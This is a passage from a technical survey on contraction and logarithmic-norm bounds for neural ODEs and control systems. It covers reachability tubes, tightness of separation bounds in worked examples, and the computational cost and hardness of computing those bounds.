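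Enlarging the box until it contains the tube raises b to 3 and the final radius to 0.25e⁶, about 101. Shortening the step gives a much tighter bound here. A first step of 1.3 ends with a radius of 0.92, still inside the original box, and a second step of 0.7 with b = 3 ends with a radius of 7.5. This bound is still 2.7 times the true value because the second step applies the slope 3 to the whole segment from 0 to the perturbed state, although the slope is 1 on the inner part.

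Another way to avoid the circularity is to compute a coarse tube first. In *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, Fan and Mitra (2015) do this with the ordinary Lipschitz constant L. If all states start within r of the reference trajectory, they stay within re^(Lh) of it during a step of length h, whatever the local slopes are. Fan and Mitra build a convex set from that radius, compute an upper bound b on μ2 of the Jacobian over the set, and then replace the coarse radius with re^(bh). The coarse bound always holds, so no repetition is needed, but it can force short steps. In the scalar example, L is 3 and the coarse tube stays inside |x| ≤ 1 only for steps of up to 0.46. A known global one-sided constant can replace L, and for a contracting network it is much smaller.

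### Reachability with matrix measures

Control engineers developed these methods to enclose all the states a system can reach, usually to prove that the system avoids an unsafe set. Maidens and Arcak's *Reachability analysis of nonlinear systems using matrix measures* (2015) is an early example, and *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) cites it along with several later papers on reachability from simulated trajectories.

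Fan and Mitra simulate one trajectory from the centre of each part of the initial set and surround it with a tube. To bound μ2 over a step, they take the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part at the centre of the coarse set and add half the norm of the largest possible change in J + Jᵀ. If a tube touches the unsafe set without proving the system unsafe, their algorithm divides that part of the initial set and repeats the procedure on the pieces. The table compares its running times, in seconds, with those of two existing tools, Flow* and HyCreate, over a horizon of ten seconds.

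| System | Dimension | Fan and Mitra | Flow* | HyCreate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.38 | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 4.7 | 169 | over 300 |
| Sinusoidal tracking | 6 | 13.2 | 258 | over 300 |
| Helicopter (linear model) | 28 | 67.7 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method because its user must supply the Jacobian, a Lipschitz constant and a routine that maximises each entry of the error matrix, while the other tools need only the differential equation. Fan and Mitra also took the simulation error from the tolerance of an ordinary Matlab solver, which is not a proven bound. They planned to switch to rigorous solvers.

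The choice of norm made a large difference. For the oscillator with Jacobian rows (0, 3) and (−1, 0), μ2 is 1, but a change of coordinates lowers the rate to 0 and multiplies the bound by a single factor of √3. Such changes reduced the number of simulations for the robot arm from 1,159 to 81. Each change of coordinates introduces another conversion factor, so the algorithm keeps the same coordinates for several steps. In the error term, the printed pseudocode for this version adds the Jacobian's transpose before changing coordinates. An implementation should change coordinates first, as the accompanying lemma does, because a perturbation that cancels in J + Jᵀ in the old coordinates may not cancel in the new ones.

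The number of simulations needed rises steeply as the safety margin shrinks. For the robot arm, with an initial set of diameter 0.2, the algorithm needed five simulations to prove that the angle never exceeds 3 and 161 to prove that it never exceeds 2.15. For a bound of 2.14, it found a counterexample. Larger initial sets can also require many more simulations. For a seven-dimensional aircraft model, one simulation was enough at diameter 20, but diameter 50 required 24,001.

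Systems with random noise require a different kind of tube, because the noise can push the state arbitrarily far with a small probability. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) first encloses the noise-free states, then adds a margin that the noise exceeds with probability at most δ. It bounds the margin using μ2 of the Jacobian, which may vary with time and have either sign. The margin grows like the square root of log(1/δ), while earlier techniques gave the square root of 1/δ. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million therefore multiplies the margin by about 1.7 instead of 100.

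*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) studies a known physical system controlled by a neural network, dx/dt = f(x, N(x), w), where w is a disturbance. Their method follows the lower and upper corners of a box through a system of 2n equations. They prove that the distance between these corners and any true state obeys the usual separation bound with a disturbance. The rate c in this bound is the largest ℓ∞ logarithmic norm of the corner system's Jacobian, and ε has two parts, one from the error of the program that bounds the network's output and one from w. They bound c by the logarithmic norm of the system without the controller, plus that system's sensitivity to the control input times the Lipschitz constant of the network bounds. For dx/dt = −cx + N(x), this amounts to the method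 "Lipschitz bound plus leak".

Instead of computing c, the algorithm follows each box for a fraction of a control interval, measures how much the box has grown, and extrapolates. If the box will become too wide, the algorithm goes back and cuts it in half along every coordinate. It can reuse the original box's bounds on the network for the new parts, which avoids repeating the most demanding computation. The interval method makes the result valid, and the logarithmic norm explains why cutting where boxes grow fastest improves the result.

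Harapanahalli and colleagues compared methods on a discrete-time linear system with two states and a small ReLU controller. For each method, the table shows the result from the more accurate of the two settings they tried. A smaller area means a tighter enclosure.

| Method | Runtime (s) | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided splitting | 0.83 | 0.0075 |
| Same interval method, uniform splitting | 1.47 | 0.0090 |
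| ReachLP, uniform splitting | 3.15 | 0.010 |
| Branch and bound with LipSDP | 3.68 | 0.012 |
| ReachLP, simulation-guided splitting | 2.16 | 0.088 |

On a continuous-time vehicle model with four states and two hidden layers of 100 units, guided splitting reduced the runtime from 1.85 to 1.58 seconds and the volume of the final enclosure from 1.99 to 1.69, a modest gain over uniform splitting. The approach suits low-dimensional states because cutting a box once along each of its n coordinates produces 2^n parts. That is 16 parts for the vehicle but about 1.8 × 10^19 for the 64-dimensional flow of the MNIST classifier. For a flow of that size, a verifier would have to cut only a few coordinates at a time or rely on narrower slope intervals and shorter steps.

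## How close the bounds come to the true separation

A certificate can be loose for two reasons. The method may be too coarse, so that the computed number exceeds the network's one-sided Lipschitz constant. Even an exact constant may overestimate the separation, because it describes a worst-case state and displacement that no pair of trajectories keeps for long. A better algorithm for computing the constant fixes only the first problem. Fixing the second requires a smaller region, a different norm or a bound that follows the trajectory.

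### A two-state example

Consider the layer

dx/dt = −2x + tanh(Wx), where W has the rows (0.5, 1) and (−1, 0.5).

In the ℓ∞ norm, row i of the Jacobian contributes −2 + 1.5s_i, so the one-sided Lipschitz constant is −0.5, which the layer attains at the origin. In the Euclidean norm, the worst corner is at slopes (1, 0) and gives a constant of −2 + (1 + √5)/4 ≈ −1.191. The semidefinite condition with P = I and T ≈ 0.894I certifies exactly this value, as does the bound −2 + (‖W‖2 + μ2(W))/2, which needs no solver. Since W is invertible, some states bring the slopes arbitrarily close to (1, 0). Both constants are therefore exact, and any remaining gap between the bounds and the true separation comes from the trajectories.

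Near the origin both slopes are almost 1, so the Jacobian is approximately −2I + W. Over time t, a small displacement then shrinks by a factor of e^(−1.5t) and rotates by t radians. At t = 1 the Euclidean factor is 0.223, compared with a bound of e^(−1.191) ≈ 0.304. The ℓ∞ factor is e^(−1.5)(cos 1 + sin 1) ≈ 0.308, compared with a bound of 0.607.

It is tempting to treat 0.223 and 0.308 as the true worst case, but other pairs stay further apart. Start one trajectory at (−20, 9.55) and another at (−19.99, 9.56). The inputs of the two units are then about −0.45 and 24.8. Unit 2 remains saturated for the whole time unit, while the input of unit 1 drifts slowly through zero. If S is the integral of unit 1's slope over that time, the displacement (1, 1) becomes

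e^(−2) (3e^(S/2) − 2, 1).

Numerical integration gives S ≈ 0.937, so the Euclidean distance shrinks only to 0.284 of its initial value and the ℓ∞ distance to 0.378.

| Factor at t = 1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, from 2 + ‖W‖ | 22.6 | 33.1 |
| Logarithmic-norm bound | 0.304 | 0.607 |
| ℓ2 bound converted to ℓ∞ | – | 0.430 |
| Pair that starts near (−20, 9.55) | 0.284 | 0.378 |
| Pairs near the origin | 0.223 | 0.308 |

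The true Euclidean worst case therefore lies between 0.284 and 0.304, so the bound can be improved by at most 7%. The same bound would look 36% too large if it were compared only with trajectories near the origin. The Lipschitz bound would fail even with the exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant, about 2.38, which would allow the distance to grow by a factor of 10.8.

The direct ℓ∞ bound is much looser. After t ≈ 0.50, using the Euclidean rate and multiplying by the conversion factor of √2 gives a tighter bound, even when the initial and final distances are both measured in ℓ∞.

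### Slopes and states that do not occur

Suppose both trajectories start in the box where |x_i| ≤ 2/3. The origin is an equilibrium and the layer contracts in ℓ∞, so neither trajectory leaves the box. Inside it, the inputs of both units lie between −1 and 1, so the slopes of tanh are at least 0.42. The Euclidean bound on the rate improves from −1.191 to −1.32. The ℓ∞ constant stays at −0.5 because the box contains the origin.

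The value −1.32 now overestimates the largest logarithmic norm over the states in the box, which is about −1.35. The value −1.32 comes from the slopes (1, 0.42), which require inputs of 0 and ±1 to the units. Only the states (−0.8, 0.4) and (0.8, −0.4) produce those inputs, and both are outside the box. At t = 1, including the unreachable slopes raises the separation bound from 0.259 to 0.267.

A verifier can detect this kind of slack by looking for a state that produces the worst slope matrix. For a ReLU layer, a linear program can decide whether a given on-off pattern occurs anywhere in the region. Without such a check, a suitable condition on the rank of the weights may be enough to rule out the slack. For fields with a hidden layer, Davydov and colleagues write the largest ℓ∞ logarithmic norm over all slopes as a mixed-integer linear program. They state that this maximum equals the one-sided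 Lipschitz constant if the input weights have full rank and there are at least as many hidden units as state coordinates.

That inequality should point the other way, because full rank makes every slope pattern reachable only if the hidden layer is no wider than the state. If the layer is wider, the program's value is only an upper bound. For example, the field ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has one state coordinate and two hidden units, and its input weights, 1 and −1, have full rank. The field equals x, so its constant is 1, but the program returns 2 because it switches both units on at once, which no input does.

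Even a reachable state may matter little if trajectories soon leave it. Every trajectory in the box approaches the origin at a rate of at least 0.5 in ℓ∞, so the box that contains both states shrinks and the smallest possible slope rises. Recomputing the Euclidean rate as the box shrinks and integrating it over one time unit lowers the factor from 0.267 to 0.255.

Knowing one of the two trajectories tightens the bound further. If one stays at the origin, the proof requires only the average slope of tanh between 0 and each of the other state's inputs. For an input z, this average is tanh(z)/z, which is at least 0.76 in the box, although the slope itself can be as low as 0.42. The Euclidean rate improves to −1.43 and the factor at t = 1 to 0.240. This rate bounds only the distance to that one trajectory, but that may be enough to certify the classification of a particular image.

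*A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* applies this idea to reachability. Earlier methods simulated a reference trajectory but then bounded the logarithmic norm over all Jacobians in the surrounding region, as if neither state were known. The new method replaces the interval matrix of Jacobians with a "mixed" one that uses the known trajectory, and an existing reachability algorithm can use this matrix without other changes.

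### Directions, signs and a single rate

The logarithmic norm at a state is the fastest rate at which any small displacement can grow there. A displacement matches that rate over time only if it keeps pointing in a direction of fastest growth. In the Euclidean norm, it must therefore remain a leading eigenvector of the Jacobian's symmetric part as the Jacobian changes.

Near the origin of the example, the displacement (1, 1) at first shrinks in ℓ∞ at the rate 0.5, the slowest rate the bound allows. Its second coordinate shrinks faster, at the rate 2.5, so the displacement turns away from the diagonal. As it turns, its rate of decay rises from 0.5 to 2.5, then drops back to 0.5 when the other coordinate becomes the larger one, for an average rate of 1.5.

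To separate this effect from the effect of the states, integrate μ(Df(x(t))) along one simulated trajectory and take the exponential. The result bounds the growth of very small displacements from that trajectory. The difference between it and the global bound comes from the states, and the remaining difference from the true factor comes from the directions. For the two pairs in the example, the values at t = 1 are:

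| Trajectory | Norm | Global bound | Bound along the trajectory | Actual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the origin | ℓ2 | 0.304 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Near the origin | ℓ∞ | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.308 |
| From (−20, 9.55) | ℓ2 | 0.304 | 0.289 | 0.284 |
| From (−20, 9.55) | ℓ∞ | 0.607 | 0.552 | 0.378 |

In the Euclidean norm, nearly all the slack comes from taking the worst case over states, so a smaller region would tighten the bound. In ℓ∞, most of it comes from taking the worst case over directions. Even a very small region around the origin would leave the bound at 0.607, so tightening it further requires a different norm.

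Direction accounts for so much of the looseness in the ℓ∞ bound because the formula discards the signs of the connections between units. Replacing the −1 in W with +1 leaves the bound unchanged. In the new network, the displacement (1, 1) keeps its direction near the origin and shrinks at the rate 0.5 forever, so the bound is exact. Since the formula gives both networks the same bound, that bound must hold for the one that contracts more slowly.

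Comparing the spectral abscissa of the Jacobian at the worst slopes with that of its Metzler majorant shows whether ignoring the signs of the off-diagonal entries loosens the bound. In the example they are −1.5 and −0.5. If the two agree, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms with diagonal weights can come arbitrarily close to the best possible rate for that Jacobian. Davydov and colleagues give the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) as a case where they differ. Its spectral abscissa and Euclidean logarithmic norm are both 1, but its majorant's spectral abscissa is 2, so no diagonal weights bring the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ bound below 2. In the linear system with this matrix, the ℓ∞ distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most 184 over five time units, while the bound allows a factor of about 22,000.

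General weights do not always improve the bound. In the tanh example, the Jacobian at the origin has eigenvalues −1.5 ± i. The eigenvalue cone of Kuang and Lin implies that no weighted ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm can certify a rate better than −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 for this Jacobian, and the unweighted norm already achieves that rate.

Using a single growth rate for all coordinates can also loosen the bounds. *TIRA* (2019), a toolbox that encloses reachable sets in boxes, can use a matrix of growth rates instead. Its diagonal entries bound those of the Jacobian, and its off-diagonal entries bound the absolute values of the Jacobian's off-diagonal entries. The matrix exponential then gives a separate bound for each coordinate. In the example, the growth matrix has the rows (−1.5, 1) and (1, −1.5). If only the first coordinate is uncertain, by δ, the bounds at t = 1 are 0.344δ and 0.262δ, whereas the scalar rate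 gives 0.607δ for both. If both coordinates are uncertain by δ, the matrix also gives 0.607δ for both.

A large difference between the coordinate bounds and the scalar bound therefore indicates this kind of slack. *TIRA* also describes a compromise that divides the coordinates into groups and uses one row and column of the matrix for each group. The growth matrix still ignores signs, so it cannot recover the accuracy lost by using the Metzler majorant.

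### tanh and ReLU on trajectories

Replacing tanh by ReLU leaves both global constants of the example unchanged, but the trajectories behave differently. Write z = Wx for the inputs of the two units. While unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, the inputs follow

dz_1/dt = −1.5z_1 and dz_2/dt = −2z_2 − z_1.

If a trajectory starts with the first input positive and the second negative, the inputs keep those signs forever. The first stays positive, and the second cannot rise to zero because it would be decreasing there. One such trajectory starts at (1.2, 0.4), where the inputs are 1 and −1. The slopes that are worst for the Euclidean norm therefore persist along every trajectory that starts in this quarter of the plane.

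With tanh, the worst slopes are temporary. When unit 2 is saturated at 1, it pushes the input of unit 1 through zero at speed 1, so the slope of unit 1 stays above 0.9 for only about 0.7 time units. If unit 2 remains saturated, the input then settles near 0.64, where the slope is 0.68.

The ReLU trajectories in this pattern have a simple closed formula, which shows how the slack develops over time.

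| Time | ℓ2 factor | ℓ2 bound | ℓ∞ factor | ℓ2 bound converted to ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.298 | 0.304 | 0.399 | 0.430 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.0816 | 0.0924 | 0.113 | 0.131 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.00116 | 0.00259 | 0.00157 | 0.00367 | 0.0821 |

At t = 1 the Euclidean bound is 2% too large for these pairs. At t = 5 it is more than twice the actual factor, even though the slopes have stayed at the worst corner throughout. This is because the displacement has turned towards the eigenvector with eigenvalue −1.5, so it shrinks at rate 1.5 in the long run. The ℓ∞ bound is too large by a factor of 52 at t = 5. A small error in the rate therefore has little effect over one time unit but a large effect over longer flows.

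At t = 1, no sequence of slopes between 0 and 1 can give an ℓ∞ factor above 0.399. The factor is a convex function of the initial displacement, so only the corners of the square need checking. Multiplying the displacement by e^(2t) removes the common decay. From the corner (1, 1), the second coordinate then cannot exceed 1 up to t = 1, so the first grows at most as fast as the solution of du/dt = u/2 + 1, which reaches 3e^(0.5) − 2 at t = 1. The corner (−1, −1) gives the same limit by symmetry, and the other two corners give it for the second coordinate. The true ℓ∞ worst case is therefore 0.399 for ReLU and between 0.378 and 0.399 for tanh.

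These worst-case factors are close, but shrinking the region changes the constant only for tanh. In a ReLU layer without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor doesn't change which units are active, so every box around the origin contains the worst activation pattern and has the Euclidean constant −1.191. With tanh, the constant approaches −1.5 as the box shrinks.

### Growth bounds for a layer that changes with time

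Guglielmi and colleagues computed growth bounds for a plain layer with three units, dx/dt = σ(A(t)x + b), where the weight matrix A(t) changes over a time interval of length two. At each time they searched for the slope matrix with the largest Euclidean logarithmic norm, then integrated that norm over time with the trapezoidal rule. The bound on the separation is the exponential of the integral.

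| Slope floor | Lowest rate during the interval | Integral of the rate | Growth bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.289 | 1.247 | 3.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.220 | 1.117 | 3.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.138 | 0.961 | 2.61 |
| 0.2 | −0.022 | 0.661 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | −0.408 | −0.141 | 0.87 |

Letting the rate vary with time lowers the growth bound from at least 9.8 to 1.94. At the end of the interval, A(t) equals the matrix with three local maxima from the section on the Euclidean norm. Its worst rate at a slope floor of 0.2 is 1.143, so a constant rate for the whole interval would have to be at least that large.

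With a floor of 0.5, the bound guarantees that any two trajectories end closer together than they began, provided the search and the integration were accurate. Guglielmi and colleagues describe this case as strictly contractive, but distances can still grow for part of the interval because only the integral of the logarithmic norm is negative. At t = 2, the logarithmic norm is positive even when all slopes are 1, and it reaches 0.55 with the slopes (0.5, 0.5, 1).

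The figures are also estimates of the bound rather than proven upper limits, because the trapezoidal rule introduces error and the search can stop at a local maximum.

Guglielmi and colleagues remark that trajectories may not produce the critical slopes, but that the bound is sharp if one does. The ReLU example shows that this condition is not sufficient, because its trajectories keep the critical slopes at every moment and the Euclidean factor at t = 5 is still less than half the bound. Equality also requires the displacement to follow the leading eigenvector. The team did not simulate pairs of trajectories for the three-unit layer, so the table does not show how much of the factor 3.48 a real pair could reach.

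### What simulated pairs can show

Every simulated pair gives a lower limit on the true worst-case factor, apart from numerical error, and a certificate gives an upper limit. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit is the most by which a better analysis could tighten the bound. In the tanh example, this ratio is 1.07 in the Euclidean norm. A ratio near 1 shows that the bound is tight, but a large ratio could mean either that the bound is loose or that the simulations missed the worst pair.

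The simulations and the certificate must cover the same set of starting points. For pairs that start in the box |x_i| ≤ 2/3, the bound for the shrinking box limits the Euclidean factor at t = 1 to 0.255. Sampling only from that box would miss the pair near (−20, 9.55), whose factor is 0.284. If the certificate covers only the box, trajectories that start far outside it are irrelevant, and the comparison should use the bound for the box.

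On a convex set of inputs, we can find the worst factor by which the flow scales the distance between two inputs without simulating pairs. Let Φ(T) be the sensitivity matrix, the derivative of the final state x(T) with respect to the initial state. It solves dΦ/dt = J(t)Φ from Φ(0) = I, where J(t) is the Jacobian along the trajectory. The largest norm of Φ(T) over the set equals the worst factor for pairs at any distance, because integrating Φ(T) along the segment between two inputs gives the difference between their final states. For ReLU networks, this holds if we take the supremum over inputs where the derivative exists.

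Computing the norm of Φ(T) also avoids guessing a direction. Suppose that, with 64 coordinates, displacements in one direction keep their full length and those in all other directions shrink to almost nothing. A random displacement then ends with a root-mean-square length of 1/8 of its initial value, while the norm of Φ(T) is 1. A verifier can then use gradient ascent on the starting point to increase this norm. The result is still a lower limit, since the search may stop at a local maximum.

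Simulations give a guarantee only when combined with a bound on what happens between them. *Geometric Reachability for Attitude Control Systems via Contraction Theory* (2025) provides such a bound for systems that control the orientation of a rigid body. Its algorithm, ConReach, simulates finitely many trajectories and expands the region around each by a factor derived from a contraction bound, which accounts for the inputs that were not simulated. It divides the time interval into segments and, for each one, chooses the rate and norm weights that make the region at the end of the segment as small as possible. This reduces the overestimate that comes from using one rate and one norm throughout.

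### Published comparisons

Few studies of neural flows seem to compare logarithmic-norm bounds directly with simulated separation. *DeNOTS* (2024), which proposes a neural ODE for time series, tests the tightness of its error bounds with a scalar equation that can be solved by hand. The model receives a constant input A when the correct input is B, and its state follows dh/dt = A − εh. Starting from zero, the state ends up (A − B)/ε away from the correct value, and the square of this error matches the bound. With ε = 0.1, an input error of 0.01 leads to an eventual error of 0.1 in the state.

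The scalar linear example proves that no better bound can follow from the same constants. It does not measure the slack for a trained network, where slack can come from slope patterns that the bound allows for but that never occur, from directions that rotate, and from differing rates, all of which are absent in a scalar linear equation.

In their robustness experiments, De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues control the growth bound of a trained flow but test the classifiers by their accuracy under attack, which does not measure how close the bound comes to the true separation. Accuracy depends on the outer layers and on the distance to the decision boundary, so a smaller growth bound need not give higher accuracy. On MNIST with an attack of size 0.06, the model with the field −Wᵀσ(Wx + bias), which never expands Euclidean distances, classified 74.5% of the images correctly. The model with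 the minimal weight change, whose flow may expand these distances, classified 83.7% correctly.

On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, accuracy under an attack of the same size was 46.0% for the model that shifts W by a multiple of the identity and 44.0% for the model that makes the minimal change to W, the reverse of their order on MNIST. Restricting the minimal change to the diagonal of W gave 53.0%, while the standard network scored 10.9%. Stabilising the flow clearly improved accuracy in these tests, but accuracy does not measure how far apart the trajectories were.

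Changing the solver can also alter the accuracy while the condition on the flow stays the same. Guglielmi and colleagues tested their stabilised MNIST classifier with Euler steps between 0.01 and 0.33. At an attack size of 0.06, accuracy rose from 58.8% with the smallest step to 63.5% with the largest, while accuracy on clean images fell from 97.0% to 94.7%. Measuring the bound's tightness would require dividing ‖x(T) − y(T)‖ for the attacked and clean inputs, in the certificate's norm, by the distance between the two states when they enter the flow.

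## What the bounds cost to compute

A slow method is acceptable for certifying a finished network once. But training may need a new bound after every weight update, so computing the bound should take no more operations than the update. The table gives rough operation counts for a layer with n units, without constant factors. It assumes 100 iterations for the dominant eigenvector, 20 steps for the slope search, and 20 bisection steps, which narrow the range for b about a millionfold.

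| Method | What it delivers | Order | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row or column sums | exact μ∞ or μ1 of a matrix | n² | 4,100 | 10^6 |
| Dominant eigenvector | best diagonal weights for one majorant | 100n² | 410,000 | 10^8 |
| Eigenvalue of the symmetric part | exact μ2 of a matrix | n³ | 260,000 | 10^9 |
| Slope search | lower bound on the largest μ2 | 20n³ | 5.2 million | 2 × 10^10 |
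| Semidefinite program, P fixed | upper bound on the largest μ2 | n^3.5 | 2.1 million | 3 × 10^10 |
| Bisection over linear programs | best diagonal weights for several matrices | 20n^3.5 | 42 million | 6 × 10^11 |
| All corners of the slope box | exact largest μ2 | 2^n n³ | 5 × 10^24 | 10^310 |

At 10^11 operations per second, the linear programs for 1,000 units take a few seconds, while checking every corner for 64 units takes 1.5 million years. The closed formulas for one layer in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ only require evaluating the first row of the table twice.

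The exponent 3.5 for semidefinite programs comes from Kuang and Lin, who say it depends on the problem and the model of computation. It is plausible when P is fixed and only the n multipliers are unknown. A free P adds n(n + 1)/2 unknowns, and a standard interior-point solver has to solve a dense linear system in all the unknowns at every iteration. For n = 64, there are 2,144 unknowns and each iteration takes about 10^10 operations. For n = 1,000, there are 501,500 unknowns, and storing the system alone takes about two terabytes.

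### Deep vector fields and split regions

For a deep vector field, bounding the Jacobian can take far more computation than calculating the logarithmic norm. With a 64-coordinate state and three hidden layers of 256 units, evaluating the field once takes about 164,000 multiplications. Multiplying out the Jacobian at a single state takes 9.4 million, and computing interval bounds on its entries takes about twice that, because each matrix product needs one calculation for the centre and one for the radius. The row sums for the logarithmic norm then take 4,100 operations.

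With a single hidden layer, the verifier can avoid this computation by bounding one hidden unit at a time, which requires only the absolute row sums of W1 and one pass over the entries of W2 and W1. For 256 hidden units, that is about 33,000 operations, compared with a million for entrywise intervals.

Splitting the region into boxes multiplies all these counts. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, trains a neural controller for a known physical system together with a second network that supplies a state-dependent norm. For each box of states, interval arithmetic gives a single matrix G that bounds, entry by entry, the Metzler majorant of the symmetric matrix in the contraction condition. The condition holds throughout the box if G has no positive eigenvalue. If the test fails, the verifier can halve the box along every coordinate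 and repeat the test on each smaller box.

Davydov tested the method on an inverted pendulum, which has two states, using at least 16 × 16 boxes. Training took 20,000 epochs, or at least 5.1 million box evaluations, and the resulting certificate covered angles up to 160° either side of upright. With 16 intervals per coordinate, four states would need 65,536 boxes, six would need about 17 million, and 64 would need about 10^77. The varying norm requires more computation than a constant one because the verifier also has to bound the gradient of each of the n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries in the norm's matrix.

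### Which problems are hard

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, including many for which no such algorithm is known. Kuang and Lin note that approximating the Lipschitz constant of a general neural network to arbitrary accuracy is NP-hard. For ReLU networks, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing the constant is hard for networks with two or more layers, and that approximating it is hard for those with three or more. A low input dimension d gives only limited help, because under standard assumptions no algorithm runs in time g(d) times a polynomial in the size of the network, for any function g.

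A short argument extends these results to one-sided constants. Let g be any network and consider the vector field

dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = g(x).

Its Jacobian has one nonzero block, Dg, which lies off the diagonal. The logarithmic norm therefore equals ‖Dg‖ in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and ‖Dg‖/2 in the Euclidean norm, so an algorithm for one-sided Lipschitz constants would also compute ordinary ones with the same relative accuracy.

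These results concern whole networks. The verifier's subproblems are simpler, and their status varies.

For a matrix whose entries range independently over intervals, the largest μ1 and μ∞ are easy to compute, but the largest μ2 is not. *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (2016) lists as coNP-hard the problem of deciding whether every symmetric matrix with entries in given intervals has only negative eigenvalues. (A problem is coNP-hard if its complement, with "yes" and "no" exchanged, is NP-hard.) This is equivalent to deciding whether μ2 is negative for every matrix within those intervals. Davydov's matrix G gives an upper bound on the largest μ2 with one eigenvalue computation, and the bound is exact if every off-diagonal interval extends at least as far above zero as below it.

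Maximising μ2 over a box of slopes is a case of the matrix cube problem, which is to decide whether A0 + Σ t_k A_k remains positive semidefinite for all t in a cube. *Matrix Cubes Parametrized by Eigenvalues* (2008) describes this problem as NP-hard. In a single layer, however, each A_k has rank at most two, because a slope affects only one row of W, so this special case may be easier. *An Overview of Polynomially Computable Characteristics of Special Interval Matrices* (2017) shows that restricting uncertainty to the diagonal makes some interval matrix problems easier but leaves others hard. Computing exact bounds on the third power of an interval matrix is NP-hard in general but takes polynomial time under this restriction, while checking that none of the matrices is singular remains coNP-hard. For the slope box of a single layer, there seems to be no published hardness proof or polynomial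 algorithm.

*Dilations, Linear Matrix Inequalities, the Matrix Cube Problem and Beta Distributions* (2014) recalls that a natural relaxation of the matrix cube problem has a computable error bound. For one layer, this relaxation is the semidefinite condition with P = I, and for matrices of rank two the error bound involves the factor π/2. The best b(T) is at most the true maximum of μ2 when each slope interval is widened about its midpoint by a factor of π/2. In the ring of three units, b(T) was 0.866 and the true maximum was 0.707. Widening the slope interval by this factor raises the true maximum to 1.11, so b(T) is well below the guaranteed limit.

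The NP-hardness of the hidden-layer problem in ℓ∞ follows from a known result, although it doesn't seem to have been published for logarithmic norms. Let C be a positive definite matrix. For each row q of C, create two hidden units with input weights q and −q, and connect both to coordinate i with weight 1. In the formula for row i, the pair contributes max(0, qe) + max(0, −qe) = |qe|, where e is a vector of signs. These contributions sum to ‖Ce‖1, and the maximum over e is the ∞-to-1 norm of C. Because C is positive definite, this norm equals the largest value of eᵀCe. *Computing the spectral decomposition of interval matrices* (2019) cites the NP-hardness of maximising a quadratic form over a box, and the hard cases include positive definite forms.

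### Faster Lipschitz bounds and what carries over

Recent work on scalable bounds mostly concerns the ordinary Euclidean Lipschitz constant. LipSDP has one multiplier for each hidden unit, and its computing time grows as n^3.5 for n units, so doubling the depth multiplies the time by about 11. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones, one for each layer, so computing time grows linearly with depth. A user can therefore time the first layer and estimate the total before choosing between the accurate, fast and closed-form variants. Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over conventional semidefinite methods, and the closed-form variant gives almost instantaneous results.

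Syed and Hu compared their closed formulas with ECLipsE-Fast, an earlier closed-form method by Xu and Sivaranjani. On deep random networks with 80 to 160 units per layer, the variants that use row sums ran faster than ECLipsE-Fast. For a network of 100 layers with 100 units each, one of these variants also gave a bound of 67.6, compared with 74.6 for ECLipsE-Fast. On a three-layer MNIST network with 400 units per layer, the same variant gave a larger bound than ECLipsE-Fast, 21.4 instead of 19.9. Since the formulas take little compute, it makes sense to compute several bounds and keep the smallest.

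Subtracting a uniform leak from the bound given by any of these methods yields a one-sided bound, but it is often loose. The slope refinement in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* can be applied to one-sided bounds without this loss. For inputs within δ of a centre, it limits how far each unit's input can move to δ times that unit's own Lipschitz constant, and the resulting slope intervals can be used in any of the one-sided formulas.

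The layer-by-layer recursion could carry over through the shift by γx from the structure theorem, which in the Euclidean norm gives only an upper bound:

osL(f) ≤ Lip(f + γx) − γ, for every γ ≥ 0.

A feedforward network that computes f + γx must carry the state x unchanged through its hidden layers. Extra neurons with slope exactly 1 can do this, because Xu and Sivaranjani allow a different slope interval for every neuron. Their closed-form variant is unsuitable because it replaces every positive lower slope limit with 0, and the extra neurons then no longer copy the state. Nobody seems to have tested the construction. The choice of γ is also a compromise, because a larger γ reduces the excess in the bound but amplifies errors in the Lipschitz constant. For the rotation with Lipschitz constant 10, the excess in the Euclidean norm is about 50/γ, so γ = 1,000 leaves an excess of 0.05. At that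 value, a relative error of one in a million in the Lipschitz constant shifts the rate by 0.001.

### Repeated evaluation during training

Two regularisers in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* show how much computation a surrogate can save. The more general one penalises Jacobian eigenvalues that violate the contraction condition, evaluating the Jacobian at every Euler step for every training image. The MNIST model has eight channels of roughly 28 × 28 values, so its state has between 5,000 and 6,300 coordinates. With ten Euler steps and 60,000 images, full eigenvalue computations would take around 10^17 operations per epoch.

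The other regulariser uses only the weights of the convolution, 576 numbers in this model. Let the activation slopes lie in [d1, d2] with d1 > 0. For each channel, let c be the centre weight of the filter from the channel to itself, and S the sum of the absolute values of all filter weights into the channel plus the same sum for those out of it. The penalty is the positive part of

ρ + 2(d1 + d2)c + d2 S,

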